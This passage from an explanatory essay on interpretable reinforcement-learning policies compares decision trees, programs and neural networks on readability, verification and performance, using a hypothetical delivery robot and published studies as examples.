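A program can include arithmetic and loops, so it may express in a few lines what a tree would need hundreds of branches to express. But there is less evidence about programs. Saulières lists only three works that learn a program directly and five that extract one from a network. Bastani and colleagues report that one early program method did worse than neural networks even on cart-pole.

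Supporters of programs often argue that programs make up for lower task performance by coping better with situations that differ from training. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) found that the networks' apparent disadvantage sometimes came from variables that earlier researchers had failed to control. One difference was that networks tend to optimise the reward function more thoroughly than programs do, which makes them more sensitive to how the designers wrote it. If a robot's designers reward speed too heavily, for example, a network may learn to race through puddles, while a program that optimises less thoroughly never learns to go that fast. The paper leaves open that programs may have an advantage, and proposes testing them on problems that require structures neural networks fail to learn, such as a stack, a list from which the last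 item added is the first removed.

### Small is not the same as readable

None of the tree comparisons above tested whether people could read the policies. Vos and Verwer chose a limit of three levels but acknowledge that the right limit is debatable. Marton and colleagues counted nodes, and Ringer and Tokic counted leaves. Ringer and Tokic note, however, that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one, and call for user studies.

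Kohler and colleagues looked for better substitutes for the effort of understanding a policy. They wrote out every policy as a program with no hidden operations, then measured how long a computer took to choose an action and how much memory the program used. Time stands in for the effort of following one decision, and memory for the effort of reading the whole policy. Choosing an action with a balanced tree of 1,024 leaves takes only 10 tests, but the whole tree contains 1,023, so a supervisor could check why the robot turned left but could not keep the whole policy in mind.

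The two measures sometimes disagreed. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree when measured by size. Kohler and colleagues say their measures lead to similar conclusions to those of user studies, but the studies they cite were about classification models, not agents.

The best direct evidence comes from the highway study by Tambwekar and Gombolay, in which people predicted a car's moves better with a tree than with text. That tree had three levels, like Vos and Verwer's trees, so the study is not evidence that anyone could understand the 769-node tree for Pong.

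A tree can also leave part of the policy unexplained when another program computes its inputs. The Pong tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which a separate program extracts from the screen. The delivery robot's tree might test whether the path is dark, but a neural network would probably have to find the path in the camera image and classify its colour. If that network mistook a shadow for dark stone, the tree would show what the robot did next but not what caused the mistake.

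### What reading the policy can save

Average return doesn't measure one of the main benefits of a readable policy, that people can find its faults before they cause losses. Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. Their 31-node tree scored perfectly in tests on a simplified version of Pong, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

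The original network didn't have this fault, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others. Checking a network is much slower than checking a tree. In the full game, testing how far the input could change without altering the action took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

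Marton and colleagues found a fault in an agent by reading its decision tree. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid while avoiding lava, and during training the goal was always in the same corner. SYMPOL's tree solved the task as reliably as the other methods. But the questions in the tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. The neural policies failed in the same way, although this had not been obvious from their scores or weights. After training with the goal and lava in random positions, SYMPOL produced a tree that made the agent look for the goal.

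A supervisor who read the rule "if the path is dark, go round" in the delivery robot's tree could have predicted the detours on dry days before anyone complained. Even if the tree earned slightly less reward than the network in the simulator, it might still be the better choice on the campus because the supervisor could find that fault early.

### Is the trade-off real?

Gunning and Aha's graph for the DARPA programme showed accuracy falling as explainability rose. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replied that the supposed trade-off is often a myth. Vos and Verwer cite both positions as background to their experiments.

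Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) later extended the argument to sequential decisions in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*. They prove that, for a maze with k obstacles in d dimensions, a decision tree with a depth of order log k + 2^d can represent an optimal policy. In a two-dimensional maze, doubling the number of obstacles therefore adds only a fixed number of levels.

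This proves that the class can express an optimal policy, but not that a training method will find one. The result also depends on what counts as readable. Each question in these trees compares a weighted sum of coordinates with a threshold, for example "is 0.6 × east + 0.8 × north more than 12?" Kohler and colleagues ask how Mansour and colleagues can be sure that people would understand such trees. The depth limit restricts only the number of questions behind a single decision, so the whole tree may still be large.

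The evidence supports Rudin for small tasks whose features already mean something to people. In most of Vos and Verwer's tasks, seven well-chosen questions were enough. The DARPA graph fairly describes what current methods achieve on walking robots and complex video games, but it presents the loss as a property of readable models. Nobody knows how well the best tree with 1,024 leaves would control the half-cheetah, so it is unclear how much of the 44 per cent loss is due to readability itself.

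The developer of the delivery robot only needs to answer this for her own robot. She can train several small trees, both directly and by extraction, and compare the best one with the strongest network she can build. The difference in their performance is the most she has to give up for readability, relative to that network, because a better tree might still exist.

### Acting as people expect

A robot can also lose return by changing its behaviour to match what observers expect. Baier and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues on using such explicable behaviour to avoid confusing people, and distinguish it from legible behaviour, which makes the robot's intention clear. A legible robot could swing wide before a junction to show which way it will turn, even if an observer thinks that is the wrong way.

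A simple objective for an explicable agent subtracts a penalty for surprise from the return:

maximise J(π) − β D(π)

Here D(π) measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from what the observer expects, and β is how much return the designers would give up to reduce D(π) by one unit.

The supervisor who thinks water is harmless expects the robot to take the short route on a wet day. The robot could do as she expects, or it could take the long route, with or without an explanation. Suppose an unexpected route counts as 1 unit of surprise, a message carries a penalty of 0.5, and the message convinces 6 out of 10 supervisors. The average surprise after the message is then 0.4.

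| Choice (invented figures) | Return | β = 0.5 | β = 4 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, as expected | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Long route, no message | 3.5 | **3.0** | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Long route with a message | 3.5 − 0.5 | 2.8 | **1.4** | 0.6 |

When surprise matters little, the robot should take the long route and say nothing. When it matters more, explaining is worth the penalty for sending a message. Once β, the weight on surprise, is above 5, the robot should take the short, wet route to avoid confusing anyone, even though this lowers its return by 2.5 and risks a fall. A more convincing message would make the robot less likely to choose this route. If the message convinced everybody, explaining would be better than taking the short route at any value of β.

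Meeting expectations is therefore most useful when the robot can't explain itself, for instance to an oncoming cyclist. It is a poor way to deal with a supervisor who has a false belief about water, because the robot would perform worse on every wet day, while one successful message could permanently correct her belief.

Sometimes the observer is right and the agent is wrong. On a dry day with dark paving, the supervisor expects the robot to take the short route, which is actually worth 5.5, but it takes the long route, worth 3.5. Following her expectation would gain 2.0, but it would also hide the robot's fault, because the robot would behave sensibly whenever it had access to her expectation and go back to avoiding dark paving when it didn't.

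### Keeping the network and explaining it afterwards

If neither a tree nor a change in behaviour is acceptable, the developer can keep the network as the policy and produce explanations after training. A saliency map or a surrogate tree doesn't affect the robot's choices, so the policy's return stays the same. (Reward decomposition may alter the return because it changes how the agent trains.) However, explanations produced after training may be unfaithful. Vos and Verwer again cite Rudin, who argues that explanations of an opaque model can't capture its full complexity and may mislead the people who rely on them.

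Ringer and Tokic's tree for the half-cheetah robot gets 44 per cent less reward than the network when it controls the robot. A developer can avoid that loss by leaving the network in control and using the tree only to explain it. But the explanation then describes a much worse runner, so the tree's actions must differ from the network's in ways that affect performance.

Before the developer shows supervisors a surrogate tree, she can test it by letting it drive the robot in a simulator. A large fall in return means the tree is wrong about some important decisions, even if its fidelity is 99 per cent. A small fall is weaker evidence that the tree is right, because a false rule about wet paving could earn as much return as the true rule about dark paving. But if the tree earns as much return as the network wherever the robot will work, she could let the tree drive the robot instead, and the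 supervisors would then be reading the policy itself.
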